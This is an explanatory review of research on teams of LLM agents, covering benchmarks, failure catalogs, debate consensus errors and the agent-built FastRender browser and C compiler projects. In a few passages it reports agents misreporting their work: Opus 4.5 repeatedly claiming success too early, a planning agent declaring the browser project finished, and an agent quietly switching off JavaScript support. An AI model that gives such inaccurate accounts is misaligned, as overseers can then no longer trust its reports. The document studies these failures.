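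In PlanCraft, an agent has to make an object in the game Minecraft, and each action depends on the one before. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, put six blocks in place and crafted the wall. When a team did the same task, one agent researched the recipe, another checked an inventory that every agent could already see, and only the third did anything necessary.

The teams' gain on financial research may come partly from extra work as well as from the division of labor. Kim and colleagues say they gave every system the same budget, but according to their appendix, a single agent was allowed 10 steps, while the three workers in an orchestrated team could take up to 45 between them. On average, the single agent took 7.2 turns and the orchestrated team 27.7. A single agent with more steps might have closed part of the gap. Unequal budgets are a less likely explanation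 for the PlanCraft losses, because the teams did worse there despite taking more turns.

The paper reports that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times and orchestrated teams only 4.4 times. These figures estimate how much extra work coordination failures caused, based on the tokens in the agents' records, not how many more wrong answers the teams gave. Across all six benchmarks, the single agent failed 53.4% of tasks, independent teams 63.0% and orchestrated teams 53.7%. An orchestrator that checks the workers' results before merging them seems to help, but on average it only brought the team back to about the level of one agent.

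### When a single agent is already good

Kim and colleagues also conclude that teams stop helping once a single agent solves about 45% of the tasks. A stronger agent leaves fewer failures for a team to fix, but the agents still have to coordinate. *More Agents Is All You Need* (2024) reported a similar pattern for voting, which raised the scores of a weak model, Llama2-13B, by 28% to 200% and those of GPT-3.5-Turbo by only 8% to 16%. These gains are relative to each model's starting score, though, so the same increase in points is a larger percentage for a weaker model.

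The 45% threshold is less certain than the paper suggests. The paper's statistical model has one term for the single agent's score and another for how that score changes the effect of adding agents. The paper cites the first term as confirmation, but that term shows only that a high single-agent score goes with a high score overall. Only the second term tests whether adding agents helps less as the single agent's score rises. Its p-value, the probability of seeing an effect at least this large if there were no real effect, is 0.004 in the simple analysis but 0.105 after accounting for having only six benchmarks. A related term, which combines the single agent's score with the measure of error growth, remains significant at 0.030, so the idea has some support.

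Small samples may also exaggerate the pattern. Each system attempted only 20 tasks on SWE-bench Verified and on Terminal-Bench, so a score could easily be off by 20 points. An unlucky run by a single agent would make its team look more helpful than it is.

The threshold has exceptions on both sides. On the financial questions, OpenAI's models averaged 46.5% alone, just above the threshold, but 79% with an orchestrator. On Terminal-Bench, single agents averaged only 34.4%, yet no multi-agent design helped much. The structure of the task seems to matter more than the single agent's score.

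Kim and colleagues later tested three newer models on web research. The best team beat the single agent by 3 points with GPT-5.2 and by 14 with both Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. Their formula had correctly predicted the best design in 87% of the held-out cases from the original tests, but for each of the three newer models it wrongly predicted that a hybrid team would be best.

### How errors add up in a chain

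Dividing PlanCraft tasks among agents hurts performance because the steps depend on one another. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time completes a task with ten such steps about 60% of the time (0.95^10).

A checker can raise this figure considerably. Suppose it catches half of the errors and the agent repairs all of those. The chance of an uncorrected error falls from 5% to 2.5% per step, and the success rate rises to 0.975^10, or 78%. If only 95% of repairs succeed, the success rate is 77%.

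The gain depends on the checker catching errors that the agent missed. If it tends to miss the same errors as the agent and catches only a quarter of them, the success rate is 68%. A checker can also lower the success rate by rejecting correct work. If it catches half of the errors but introduces an error into one of every 38 correct steps, the two effects cancel and the success rate returns to 60%.

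### Tang and colleagues' proof that depth favors teams

Tang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Importance of Task Complexity in Evaluating LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, prove that a team's relative advantage grows with the depth and width of a task. Depth, d, is the number of steps, and width, w, is the number of different abilities each step requires. If a model has a chance q of applying each ability correctly, it completes a step with probability s = q^w and the whole task with probability s^d.

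In the team, N agents attempt every step. If at least one of them is right, a further model picks the right answer with probability r. The team's success rate divided by the single agent's is then

(r(1 − (1 − s)^N) / s)^d.

If the expression in the outer brackets is greater than 1, the team has an advantage at each step, which multiplies with every further step and can grow without limit. Greater width lowers s, which makes extra attempts more valuable, but this effect has an upper limit. When s is very small, N agents are almost N times as likely as one to produce a right answer, so the ratio approaches (rN)^d.

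Suppose three agents each get a step right 90% of the time, and r is 95%. Over ten steps, a single agent succeeds 35% of the time and the team 59%. Over 100 steps, the team succeeds about 200 times as often as the single agent but still fails more than 99% of the time, so a large relative advantage can be worthless in practice. If r is only 90%, the team is slightly worse than one agent at each step and falls further behind as the number of steps grows.

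The proof is compatible with the PlanCraft results because it describes a different kind of team. In the proof, every agent repeats every step, whereas the PlanCraft teams divide a short chain of steps among their agents. The proof also assumes that agents make independent errors and that extra attempts cost nothing, and neither assumption holds in practice.

The team must also choose an answer after every step. If a team of N agents compares only finished answers, it can succeed at most N times as often as one agent, no matter how many steps the task has.

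Tang and colleagues tested the prediction with debates among copies of Qwen2.5-32B. On 900 generated mathematics problems and 2,500 writing tasks, the team's relative advantage grew with width and more strongly with depth. The writing tasks required a model to use given keywords in a given number of sentences. The two systems' writing quality usually differed by no more than about 5%, and the team gained mainly by meeting these requirements more often. The single model got only one attempt, so the budgets were unequal.

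### Long contexts against handoffs

The proof also assumes that an agent is as reliable on its hundredth step as on its first. A real agent may begin to overlook things as its context fills up with earlier work. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026) models the choice between letting one agent continue and handing the task to a fresh one.

A step's loss is −ln(1 − ε), where ε is the chance that the step fails. When ε is small, the loss is about equal to ε. Losses are convenient because they add up over a task, while probabilities of success multiply.

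A single agent's loss rises as its context grows. Let a_t be the extra loss at step t compared with a fresh agent that starts from a short note. Anchan and Sen call this the attention tax. The fresh agent instead pays a handoff tax, h, because the note may omit something. If a new agent takes over after every step, a task of L steps has L − 1 handoffs, and the team does better when

a_2 + a_3 + … + a_L > (L − 1)h.

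On short tasks, the handoffs usually hurt more than they help. If the attention tax eventually rises above h, the team overtakes the single agent at one depth and stays ahead on all longer tasks.

That depth has a simple formula if the loss rises by the same amount, λ, for every token of context. Let k be the number of tokens that each step adds and s now stand for the length of the note. The team wins when

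L > 2(h + λs) / (λk).

Anchan and Sen illustrate this with an agent that keeps the running balance of an account. Each transaction adds 400 tokens, the note has 300, λ is 0.000005 and h is 0.02. The formula gives 21.5, so the team does better when there are 22 or more transactions. With these numbers, one handoff does as much damage as carrying 4,000 extra tokens through one step. With 21 transactions, the single agent carries an average of 3,900 more tokens than a fresh agent would from the second transaction on, and with 22 the average is 4,100.

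However, handing over after every transaction is wasteful. On long tasks, the best number of steps per agent is about √(2h / (λk)), which is between four and five in this example. That number is lower when handoffs add little overhead and higher when the model copes well with long contexts.

If context length has no effect on accuracy, the single agent is never worse than the team, which agrees with Tran and Kiela's information argument. Theories that favor teams and theories that favor single agents therefore disagree partly about how well models use long contexts.

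Whether accuracy falls as the context grows can depend on what counts as a failure. Anchan and Sen gave a small open model, gpt-oss-20b, arithmetic problems preceded by up to 63,000 tokens of irrelevant text. The model got 3.5% to 6% of answers wrong at every length. But the share of responses that left the answer off the separate line the instructions required rose from 0% with the shortest context to 25.5% with the longest, so a program that reads only that line would have recorded a steep decline in accuracy.

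The model also shows why very long chains need almost perfect handoffs. Over a million steps, a handoff that fails even once in 100,000 times would ruin nearly every attempt. Meyerson and colleagues solved a million-step Towers of Hanoi puzzle without an error by having fresh agents vote on each step. The handoffs lost almost nothing because they included the exact position of every disk, but few business tasks have a state that can be described so completely.

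The benefit comes from managing context, and using a team is one way to do that. In this model, a single agent that writes itself a note, clears its context and continues is the same system as a team, so none of this requires a second agent in the ordinary sense.

### The ledger experiment

Anchan and Sen tested their predictions on artificial ledgers of 20, 50 and 100 transactions, with 100 ledgers of each length. Some transactions released or reversed a payment from 3 to 12 steps earlier and referred to it only by its number, so the agent had to find the amount in its context or in the note. The single agent worked through each ledger in one conversation. In the team, a new copy of the same gpt-oss-20b model took over after every five transactions.

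The single agent's error rate rose from 2.7% of transactions with fewer than 2,000 tokens of context to 71% with more than 36,000.

Anchan and Sen measured the handoff tax by having the model process 12 transactions and then continuing each ledger twice, once in the same conversation and once from a note. This isolates the effect of a handoff, which Quesma's Terminal-Bench test could not do by counting handoffs. The estimated tax was 0.036, but the margin of error ran from −0.10 to 0.18, so the true tax could be zero or several times the estimate.

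From these measurements, they calculated that the team should overtake the single agent at 10 transactions. The table shows the percentage of ledgers that each system got right. It leaves out percentage fees, because an error in the balance makes every later fee wrong, but a ledger counts as right only if every note passes on the balance correctly.

| Transactions | Single agent, predicted | Single agent, observed | Team, predicted | Team, observed |
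|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 46 | 50 | 61 | 69 |
| 50 | 1 | 6 | 27 | 24 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 11 |

The team won at every length, as predicted, but the crossing did not appear because the shortest ledger had 20 transactions. The margin of error for the crossing ran from 6 to 27 transactions, so the obvious next step is to test ledgers of 5 to 30. The single agent's predicted rates are a weak test because the researchers calculated them from the same runs. The team's rates are a better test, although the researchers chose their method of analysis only after all the runs had finished.

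The team also got the final balance right more often than the single agent, 64% versus 49% of the time on the shortest ledgers and 10% versus 0% on the longest. On the shortest ledgers, it wrote about twice as many tokens. On the longest, it wrote about the same number and read only a tenth as many, because the single agent reread its growing conversation at every step. This is a rare case of a team doing better with a similar number of tokens or fewer. However, a 10% success rate is too low for real accounting work, and the experiment covers one small model on one artificial task.

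### Slow workers and conflicting edits

Even when a task divides well, the agents have to fit their work together. Mieczkowski and colleagues compare this problem with distributed computing, in which many machines share a job. A basic result from that field, Amdahl's law, limits how much faster n workers can finish. If a share p of the work can proceed in parallel, the greatest possible speedup is

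1 / ((1 − p) + p/n).

Five workers can finish up to 3.6 times as fast as one if 90% of the work can be done in parallel, but only up to 1.2 times as fast if 20% can.

In one experiment, teams of up to five identical agents worked on sets of 20 small programming jobs. In some sets, almost all the jobs were independent, and in others most of them depended on earlier ones. Some teams had their jobs assigned in advance, while others divided the work themselves. The median speedup over a single agent was 1.36 for teams with fixed assignments and 0.88 for self-organizing teams, so the self-organizing teams were typically slower than one agent.

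Conflicting edits explain part of the difference. In a self-organizing team, two agents sometimes edited the same file at once, and one silently erased the other's changes. Agents also rewrote files that a teammate had finished, or started a job before the code it depended on existed. These teams failed a median of 19 software tests, compared with 4 for the teams with fixed assignments. Each agent's code may have been sensible, but the combined program failed because the agents worked from different versions of it.

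Under fixed assignments, one slow agent delays every agent that needs its result. The slowest agent typically finished 2.6 seconds after the average one under fixed assignments, compared with 1.4 seconds in self-organizing teams, where a faster agent could take over unfinished work. These delays are short because the jobs were small, but an agent that gets stuck for an hour could hold up a whole project. Distributed systems often give a late job to a second machine and use whichever result arrives first. An AI team could do the same, but this would mean paying for the job twice.

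Larger teams also use more tokens. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that in web development, each agent used the fewest tokens in teams of about eight, but the total kept rising as teams grew. In Mieczkowski and colleagues' tests on mostly sequential jobs, teams with fixed assignments used an average of 5.8 times as many tokens as one agent and finished only 1.13 times as fast.

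## What goes wrong when agents talk to each other

Agents working on the same job have to share information. A programmer can find the damage when one agent overwrites another's file, but a misunderstanding may leave no sign except a wrong final answer. Several groups of researchers have therefore read agents' conversations to find where they go wrong.

### Fourteen ways to fail

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, collected 1,642 complete logs of what the agents in a team wrote and did. The teams were built with seven software kits, called frameworks. In two of these frameworks, ChatDev and MetaGPT, the agents play the staff of a software company. The teams failed on 41% to 87% of tasks, depending on the framework. These rates come from test tasks in programming, mathematics and general assistance, although Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Coordination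 as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, cite them as failure rates in production.

Human experts first read a sample of traces and drew up the failure types from what they found. They then checked whether different people applied the labels in the same way, using Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of cases on which two annotators agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. The experts reached 0.88, though on a small set of traces and after refining the definitions together. OpenAI's o1 model then labeled most of the collection, so the shares below depend largely on its labels. Its agreement with the human labels was 0.77.

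| Group | Failure type | Share of failures (%) |
|---|---|---|
| System design (44%) | Repeating finished steps | 15.7 |
| | Not recognizing when to stop | 12.4 |
| | Disobeying the task's requirements | 11.8 |
| | Losing the earlier conversation | 2.8 |
| | Stepping outside an assigned role | 1.5 |
| Misalignment between agents (32%) | Acting against one's own stated reasoning | 13.2 |
| | Drifting away from the task | 7.4 |
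| | Not asking for clarification | 6.8 |
| | Restarting the conversation | 2.2 |
| | Ignoring another agent's input | 1.9 |
| | Withholding information | 0.9 |
| Checking the work (24%) | Checking incorrectly | 9.1 |
| | Checking partly or not at all | 8.2 |
| | Ending the task too early | 6.2 |

One trace shows how two of these types can combine. A supervisor agent asked a phone agent to look up some contact information and gave it an email address as the username. The phone agent read in the documentation that the username had to be a phone number, but it tried the email address anyway, and the login failed. It did not tell the supervisor about the required format, and the supervisor did not ask what had gone wrong, though either step could have saved the task. After several more failed logins, the supervisor gave up and marked the task as failed.

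Only three of the fourteen failure types (not asking, ignoring and withholding) concern what agents ask or tell one another. They account for about 10% of the failures, less than the name of the middle group suggests. A single agent can also repeat steps, stop too early or act against its own reasoning, so the catalog shows how these teams failed but not how many of the failures a single agent would have avoided.

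In *ToMAS*, Ishfaq and Melo (2026) reread many of the traces that had a label from the middle group. In 258 of them, a model that solved mathematics problems was paired with a proxy that ran programs and had no knowledge or intentions for the model to misjudge. Among 242 traces from other frameworks, the researchers found 39 in which one agent had clearly failed to account for what another knew or intended. In one, a supervisor provided account passwords when the Spotify agent needed an access token. A trace counted only if it also showed what the agent should have done instead, so 39 is a low estimate.

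Cemri and colleagues also tried to repair two of the systems. ChatDev, running on GPT-4o, solved 25.0% of a small set of programming tasks. Clearer role descriptions raised this to 34.4%. It rose to 40.6% with a new structure in which work continued until the agent playing the chief technology officer confirmed that every review had been satisfied. These percentages match 8, 11 and 13 successes in 32 tasks, so chance could explain much of the gain. On HumanEval, an easier programming test, the two changes raised ChatDev's score only from 89.6% to 90.3% and 91.5%, respectively. Better prompts added about five points to the score of AG2, another agent framework, on school mathematics.

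GPT-4o is now more than two years old, and these figures are mainly of historical interest. They showed that rewriting instructions could improve a team's results without switching to a better model, but the repaired ChatDev still failed on most of the harder tasks.

### Two copies of a model, each with half the problem

A cleaner way to measure how much conversation hurts performance is to take problems that one model can solve alone and split the information between two copies of it. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this with 32 kinds of puzzle in *The Collaboration Tax*. In a maze, for example, each copy sees about half of the squares, and neither can find the route without the other. The copies exchange messages until one declares the task finished or they reach 50 exchanges. A program scores the answer from 0 to 1, with partial credit.

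The collaboration tax is the difference between two average scores:

tax = s_alone − s_pair

Here s_alone is the model's score when it sees the whole problem, and s_pair is the score of two copies that each see half the information. If a model scores 0.90 alone and 0.72 as a pair, the tax is 0.18, or 20% of the solo score.

Sun and colleagues tested 11 models, from small ones such as Qwen3-8B to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, giving each model 50 attempts at each puzzle. On average, the models scored 28% lower when paired. In a control, one model received both partial views and had to combine them on its own. The table gives the average scores.

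| Type of puzzle | One model, whole problem | One model, both partial views | Two copies, one view each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial, such as mazes | 0.748 | 0.699 | 0.426 |
| Relational, such as family trees | 0.897 | 0.869 | 0.697 |
| Constraints, such as scheduling | 0.867 | 0.841 | 0.738 |

The conversation between the two copies, rather than the need to combine the two views, caused 80% to 86% of the total loss. In the control, a single model that had to combine the views lost at most 0.05. Splitting the views between two copies added 0.10 to 0.27 to the loss. The loss was largest on spatial puzzles, probably because one wrong step in a route spoils the steps after it.

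However, GPT-4o mini scored only 0.575 even when given the whole problem, so for weak models the tax may reflect the difficulty of the puzzles as well as the conversation. GPT-5 provides a clearer test because it scored 0.994 alone.

These tasks are also artificial and designed to require agents to communicate. A company can often avoid the problem by giving one agent all the information, and the control suggests doing so whenever the material fits in one context.

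### From an invented wall to an unchecked answer

Sun and colleagues describe four stages that a successful conversation goes through and a failed one tends to miss. Their examples come from real dialogues:

- Grounding means that every claim comes from something one of the agents can see. A copy of Sonnet 4.5 mixed up the rows and columns of its own street map and placed walls where none existed. Its partner corrected some coordinates but never questioned the walls, and they shaped the agreed route.
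- Querying means asking the partner for missing facts. Two copies of GPT-4o mini, each with six clues to a logic puzzle, announced their clues one at a time and never asked for any. They declared the puzzle finished with 1 of 12 entries correct.
- Integration means writing down the combined facts before deciding. Two copies of DeepSeek-V4-Pro agreed on the first move through a maze, and one of them then ended the task. They had never put their maps together.
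- Re-derivation means that the partner works through the answer again before accepting it. In another maze, one copy of DeepSeek drew a combined map with a wall on a certain square, then proposed a route through that square and ended the task in the same message. Its partner had no chance to notice the contradiction.

A judge model labeled which stages were present in each dialogue. As a check, four human experts labeled 100 of the dialogues, and the judge's agreement with their majority ranged from a kappa of 0.51 for re-derivation to 0.73 for integration. Two-thirds of the failed dialogues lacked at least two stages, so it is hard to tell which missing stage caused the failure. About 13% of the failed dialogues had every stage and failed for some other reason.

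The researchers got better evidence about causes by giving the agents four new instructions: cite a source for every fact, ask a specific question early, write out the combined facts before proposing an answer, and have the partner redo the work before finishing. Together, these recovered 38% of the tax (±14 points). Without the instruction to redo the work, the other three recovered only 10%. Dropping the instruction to write out the combined facts made almost no difference.

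The size of the improvement is uncertain. Sun and colleagues report an average gain of 0.079 in one table, but another comparison, over 31 of the 32 puzzles, shows a gain of 0.037, from 0.402 to 0.439. The starting score of 0.402 is far below the average of 0.62 for pairs across all the models, so these runs probably came mostly from weaker models. With the new instructions, the dialogues took fewer turns, but the messages were longer and the total text grew by 43%.

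### How groups settle on a wrong answer

Groups of more than two agents also risk false consensus, in which they agree on a wrong answer that none of them has properly checked. For *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) ran 7,300 debates among three, five or seven agents on programming tasks and questions about medicine, finance, ethics and other subjects. Most debates lasted up to five rounds, and from the second round on, the agents saw one another's answers, explanations and stated confidence.

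The researchers used language models to label the errors in 3,211 debates that went past the first round and ended with a wrong answer. They report that 95% of these debates contained a failure to recover from an error and 83% contained a flawed group decision. The 95% figure is less informative than it looks, because a debate that ends with a wrong answer has almost by definition failed to recover from an error.

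A comparison with 500 successful debates seems more informative. Reasoning mistakes were equally common in both sets, at 35%. Premature consensus, in which agents agree without independently checking the answer, appeared in 71% of the failed debates and 20% of the successful ones. Pitre and colleagues conclude that successful and failed debates differ mainly in whether the agents correct their mistakes.

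But they labeled the two groups differently. The instructions for the failed debates assumed that something had gone wrong, while those for the successful debates did not reveal the outcome. In a later part of the study, they hid the outcome of every debate and compared 152 pairs, each with one right and one wrong result on the same question. The labeling model found premature consensus in 134 of the 304 debates, about half of which reached the right answer. Much of the earlier difference may therefore come from the labeling or from the difficulty of the questions.

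The changes in the agents' answers are stronger evidence because they don't depend on how anyone interprets the conversation. In the six sets of non-programming questions, the initial majority answer was wrong in 61% of debates, and the group corrected it in about a third of those debates. When the initial majority was right, it stayed right 91% of the time. Debate corrected more answers than it made wrong, except on the ethics questions, where it made 12% wrong and corrected 3%.

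This result looks more favorable to discussion than the experiments by Choi and colleagues, but the starting accuracy may be misleading. On the medical questions, the first majority was right only 7% of the time, far below random guessing on a multiple-choice test. About half of those debates included an agent that gave no usable answer, so some of the apparent recovery probably comes from agents answering for the first time.

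Agents with a correct minority view usually lost the argument. In 13.5% of debates, the group overrode such a view and ended wrong, while in 5.8% a correct minority saw its answer prevail. The balance worsened as teams grew:

| Agents | Correct minority prevails (% of debates) | Correct minority overridden (% of debates) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7.9 | 11.4 |
| 5 | 4.1 | 14.7 |
| 7 | 2.5 | 17.7 |

Some of this change is expected, since one dissenter in a group of seven faces six opponents, compared with two in a group of three. But the change undermines the hope that a larger group will keep a good answer that only one agent has found.

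Stated confidence was little help in deciding which agent to believe. It rose by 5.5 points to 93% in debates that ended with the right answer, and by 10.5 points to 89% in debates that ended with the wrong one. The gap therefore shrank from about nine points to four, so a judge that trusted the most confident agent would have had a weaker signal after the discussion than before it.

Giving agents better evidence reduced failures far more than changing the team's structure did. On two sets of questions that each require several facts, access to retrieved documents cut the failure rate from 75% to 36%. Going from three agents to seven, assigning roles or adding a supervisor had no clear effect on the overall failure rate. This fits Tran and Kiela's argument that messages between agents add no new information.

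### Predicting a failure one round ahead

If a program could predict that a debate was about to go wrong, it could stop the discussion and require a check. Pitre and colleagues trained a simple statistical model to predict three kinds of error one round before they began. Its only inputs were how the answers were divided, how they had changed and the agents' stated confidence.

For premature consensus, the system caught 69% of cases in advance, and 60% of its warnings were correct. In 100 such debates, about 44 would reach consensus prematurely, and the system would catch about 30 of those and raise about 20 false alarms. It did worse at predicting unresolved disagreements, where only 52% of its warnings were correct. These results are useful, but they fall short of the "very high recall" claimed in the paper's introduction.

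The system did best on the third error, in which an agent gives no answer and the group never makes up for it. It caught 74% of these cases, and 88% of its warnings were correct. A rule that warns whenever an agent fails to answer caught 92% of cases, and 74% of its warnings were correct.

Nobody has yet shown that acting on these warnings improves the answers. The benefit is especially doubtful for premature consensus, which was about as common in debates that ended with the right answer as in those that ended with a wrong one. A warning would often send a group back to check a correct answer, which costs money and could lead the group to replace it with a wrong one.

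### Do stronger models make these mistakes?

The puzzles used by Sun and colleagues give the best comparison between models. Two copies of GPT-4.1 nano scored 0.352 together, and two copies of GPT-5 scored 0.932. These models differ in size as well as age, but there was also progress between the small versions. About 9% of the dialogues between copies of GPT-4.1 nano reached the limit of 50 exchanges, compared with 5% for GPT-5 nano and none for GPT-5. Working in pairs lowered the weakest models' scores by roughly half and GPT-5's by 6%.

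A 6% loss can still matter when the work has to be right every time. GPT-5 missed 0.6 points out of 100 on these puzzles when working alone and 6.8 points, about eleven times as many, when paired with another copy of itself.

For Sonnet 4.5, the score fell from 0.945 alone to 0.869 in a pair, but the test favored the single model by letting it review its answer once before submitting it. Without that review, it scored 0.899. Removing the review would therefore shrink Sonnet 4.5's tax, the score lost by working in a pair, from 0.076 to 0.030, although Sun and colleagues write that it would widen the tax if anything. On the constraint puzzles, a pair of Sonnet 4.5 agents did better than one alone, as did a pair of DeepSeek-V4-Pro agents.

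Debate gives less reason for optimism, although the evidence comes from weaker models. Pitre and colleagues used only open models, the largest with about 120 billion parameters. On a test of general knowledge, teams of Qwen-14B failed more often than teams of OpenAI's open models, mainly because the Qwen teams' answers drifted from round to round. But the choice of model made no detectable difference to how often teams agreed too early or ignored corrections.

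Nechepurenko and Shuvalov used a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, to forecast the outcomes of 100 events. They describe one case where agents that criticized one another's forecasts dropped a correct minority view, and another where a chain of agents became falsely confident. Such failures therefore still occur with a stronger model, but the sample was too small to establish which team design was worse.

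More conversation doesn't solve these problems either. In *AgentWorld*, which tests teams on long joint tasks such as construction and trading, GPT-5 Mini sent the most messages of the four main models, about 44 per task, but came third with a success rate of 36%.

The comparisons suggest that stronger models lose much less when they have to share information, and sometimes nothing. They don't show that groups of stronger models are better at recognizing a correct dissenter. None of these studies tested Opus 5, Fable 5 or GPT-6 Astra, so teams of the newest models could lose even less.

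A strong model also cannot fully make up for a weak partner. When GPT-5 had one half of a puzzle and GPT-4.1 nano the other, they scored between 0.71 and 0.76, depending on which started the conversation. That is closer to the score of two GPT-5s (0.93) than of two nanos (0.35), but still a large loss for a company that pairs an expensive orchestrator with the cheapest available worker.

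## A web browser and a C compiler written by groups of agents

Companies promote teams of agents for projects that would take people months, and puzzles and short debates cannot test how well the teams handle such work. In early 2026, two companies described projects of this size and published the code, so outsiders could check the results. Cursor, which makes a program for writing software with AI, had agents build a web browser called FastRender. Its engineer Wilson Lin announced the browser in January in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, published in February by the Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini, describes how copies of Claude wrote a compiler, which translates code written in the programming language C into instructions a processor can run.

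The table uses figures from both posts and from an interview with Lin by the programmer Simon Willison, *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (2026).

| | Cursor's browser | Anthropic's compiler |
|---|---|---|
| Main models | GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Agents at once | about 2,000 at the peak | 16 |
| Running time | close to a week | two weeks |
| Tokens | "trillions" | 2.1 billion |
| Cost | not published | just under $20,000 |
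| Size of the program | over 1 million lines | about 100,000 lines |

If "trillions" means at least two trillion, Cursor used more than 900 times as many tokens on its browser as Anthropic used on its compiler, to produce about ten times as much code. The only detailed count of Cursor's tokens comes from a screen Lin showed during the interview. One cluster of about 120 agents, working only on page styling, had used 13.4 billion tokens in 46 hours, six times the compiler's total.

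### How Cursor's agents divided the browser

Lin began with a single agent. In *Towards self-driving codebases*, a longer account from February, he says that Opus 4.5 planned the browser but soon lost track of the plan and repeatedly reported success too early. Newer OpenAI models did better. With them, one agent could build a simple browser without JavaScript, the language that makes web pages interactive, but Lin expected a complete browser to take a single agent far too long.

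His first team had no leader. Every agent read a shared file to see what the others were doing and had to lock it before making changes. Agents held the lock too long or forgot to release it, so 20 of them did the work of three at most. Dropping the locks reduced the waiting, but the agents still chose small, safe changes and avoided the hard problems. Lin then put one agent in charge of planning, supervising, reviewing and merging. That agent had too many jobs, and it sometimes stopped launching new workers or declared the project finished.

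In the final design, a planner divides the project into tasks and writes no code. It can give part of the project to another planner, which can divide that part again. Each worker takes one task, completes it in its own copy of the code and merges its changes into the shared version. It then sends the planner a handoff that includes any concerns and departures from the plan. Workers do not communicate with one another. Planners choose tasks that do not overlap, which is mostly what keeps workers from overwriting each other's work, and Lin told Willison that most changes merged without conflict. Cursor also tried having one agent check and merge everything, but hundreds of workers had to wait for it.

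The agents could consult the official web standards, and they compared screenshots of their pages with reference images. They wrote the browser in Rust, a language whose compiler rejects many faulty programs before they run. However, Lin let them submit changes with small errors because, when he had required every change to be correct, one typo could stop the whole system while many agents rushed to fix it.

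### Building and using FastRender

Cursor's announcement included a video of the browser and a link to the code, but no instructions for building it. Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, wrote that the browser "kind of works," according to Goldman (2026), in *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI to build ...*

Two days after the announcement, a programmer who writes as embedding-shapes tried to compile the code and got 34 errors. *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* (embedding-shapes, 2026) reports that the project's automatic checks were failing and that none of the latest 100 saved changes compiled cleanly. At the system's peak rate of about 1,000 changes an hour, 100 changes represent only six minutes of work, which is too little to support the post's conclusion that the browser had apparently never compiled. Still, Cursor had invited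 the public to explore the code without marking a version that worked. Lin later wrote that a system like this may need a separate branch where an agent fixes the remaining errors before release.

Cursor repaired the build and added instructions within days. Willison (2026), in a post also titled *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, then got the browser running on a Mac. Google's home page looked mostly right, but its buttons had the wrong style and a huge plus sign appeared near one of them. Willison's own blog was legible, with one quotation mark repeated several times. In the interview a few days later, GitHub, Wikipedia and CNN were usable but slow to appear. JavaScript did not work because an agent had switched off the unfinished part that runs it.

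Cursor said the agents had built the browser from scratch, but they also used existing libraries. Some were ordinary choices, such as Skia for drawing and HarfBuzz for arranging letters. Taffy is harder to reconcile with the claim, since it calculates the layout of many modern pages, a central job of a browser. One agent also added QuickJS, an existing JavaScript engine, as a stopgap while other agents were still writing the project's own engine. Lin blames his instructions, which did not say what the agents had to write themselves. The instructions for a later run listed forbidden libraries, which he says solved the problem.

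Oliver Medhurst, a former Mozilla engineer, was impressed that the browser worked at all but called it "incredibly bloated" in The Register's *Cursor shows AI agents capable of shoddy code at scale*. He pointed out that Ladybird and Servo, two browser projects of about a million lines each, do much more with less code.

### How sixteen agents shared a compiler

Carlini used no orchestrator. Each copy of Claude ran in a loop, choosing a task, working on it and starting again with an empty context. An agent claimed a task by adding a text file with the task's name to a shared folder. If two agents tried to claim the same task, the version-control program Git accepted only one claim, and the other agent had to choose another task. Each agent worked on its own copy of the code, merged in the others' changes, uploaded the result and deleted its claim. Merge conflicts were frequent, but Carlini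 says Claude could resolve them.

Carlini's agents claimed tasks by locking them, and this worked even though locks had failed at Cursor. This is probably because Carlini's agents locked separate tasks and didn't have to wait for one another, while Cursor's agents all needed the same file. The compiler's tests also provided a ready-made list of jobs, and at first each agent took a different failing test. Once 99% of the tests passed, each agent tried to get a different open-source program to compile.

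The method stopped working when the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Compiling the kernel was a single task, so all 16 agents hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's fixes. Carlini got them working separately again by using GCC, a mature compiler that is standard on Linux, as a reference. A test program compiled a random selection of the kernel's files with Claude's compiler and the rest with GCC. If the resulting kernel failed, the problem was in the files Claude's compiler had handled, and the agent could compile more of those with GCC until it had narrowed down the cause. Different selections exposed different bugs, so each agent could work on a separate one.

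Late in the project, new features began to break old ones, so Carlini added automatic checks to block such changes. He also shortened the tests' output to save context and created a quick mode that ran 1% or 10% of the tests. Each agent got a different sample, so together the agents still covered all the tests. Carlini writes that he put most of his effort into this environment, and the $20,000 bill does not include his time.

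### What outsiders found in the compiler

According to Carlini, the compiler could build a working Linux 6.9 for three families of processors, along with programs such as the database SQLite and the game Doom. It used only Rust's standard library, and the agents had no internet access. He also reported that on ordinary PC processors, it relied on GCC for part of Linux's startup code. Its own assembler and linker, which turn a compiler's output into a finished program, still had bugs, so the demonstration used GCC's. The programs it produced, he wrote, were slower than those GCC produced with all of GCC's optimization switched off.

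*CCC vs GCC* (2026), an outside test published within days, measured the slowdown by compiling SQLite with both compilers and running the same 42 database operations on each build.

| | GCC, no optimization | GCC, standard optimization | Claude's compiler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to compile SQLite | 65 seconds | 7 min 23 s | 87 seconds |
| Size of the program | 1.55 MB | 1.40 MB | 4.27 MB |
| Time to run the operations | 10.3 seconds | 6.1 seconds | 2 h 6 min |

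All the database results were correct, but the program built with Claude's compiler took 737 times as long to run as the version GCC compiled without optimization. One query accounts for about 98% of that time. Without it, Claude's version would still have been roughly 12 times slower.

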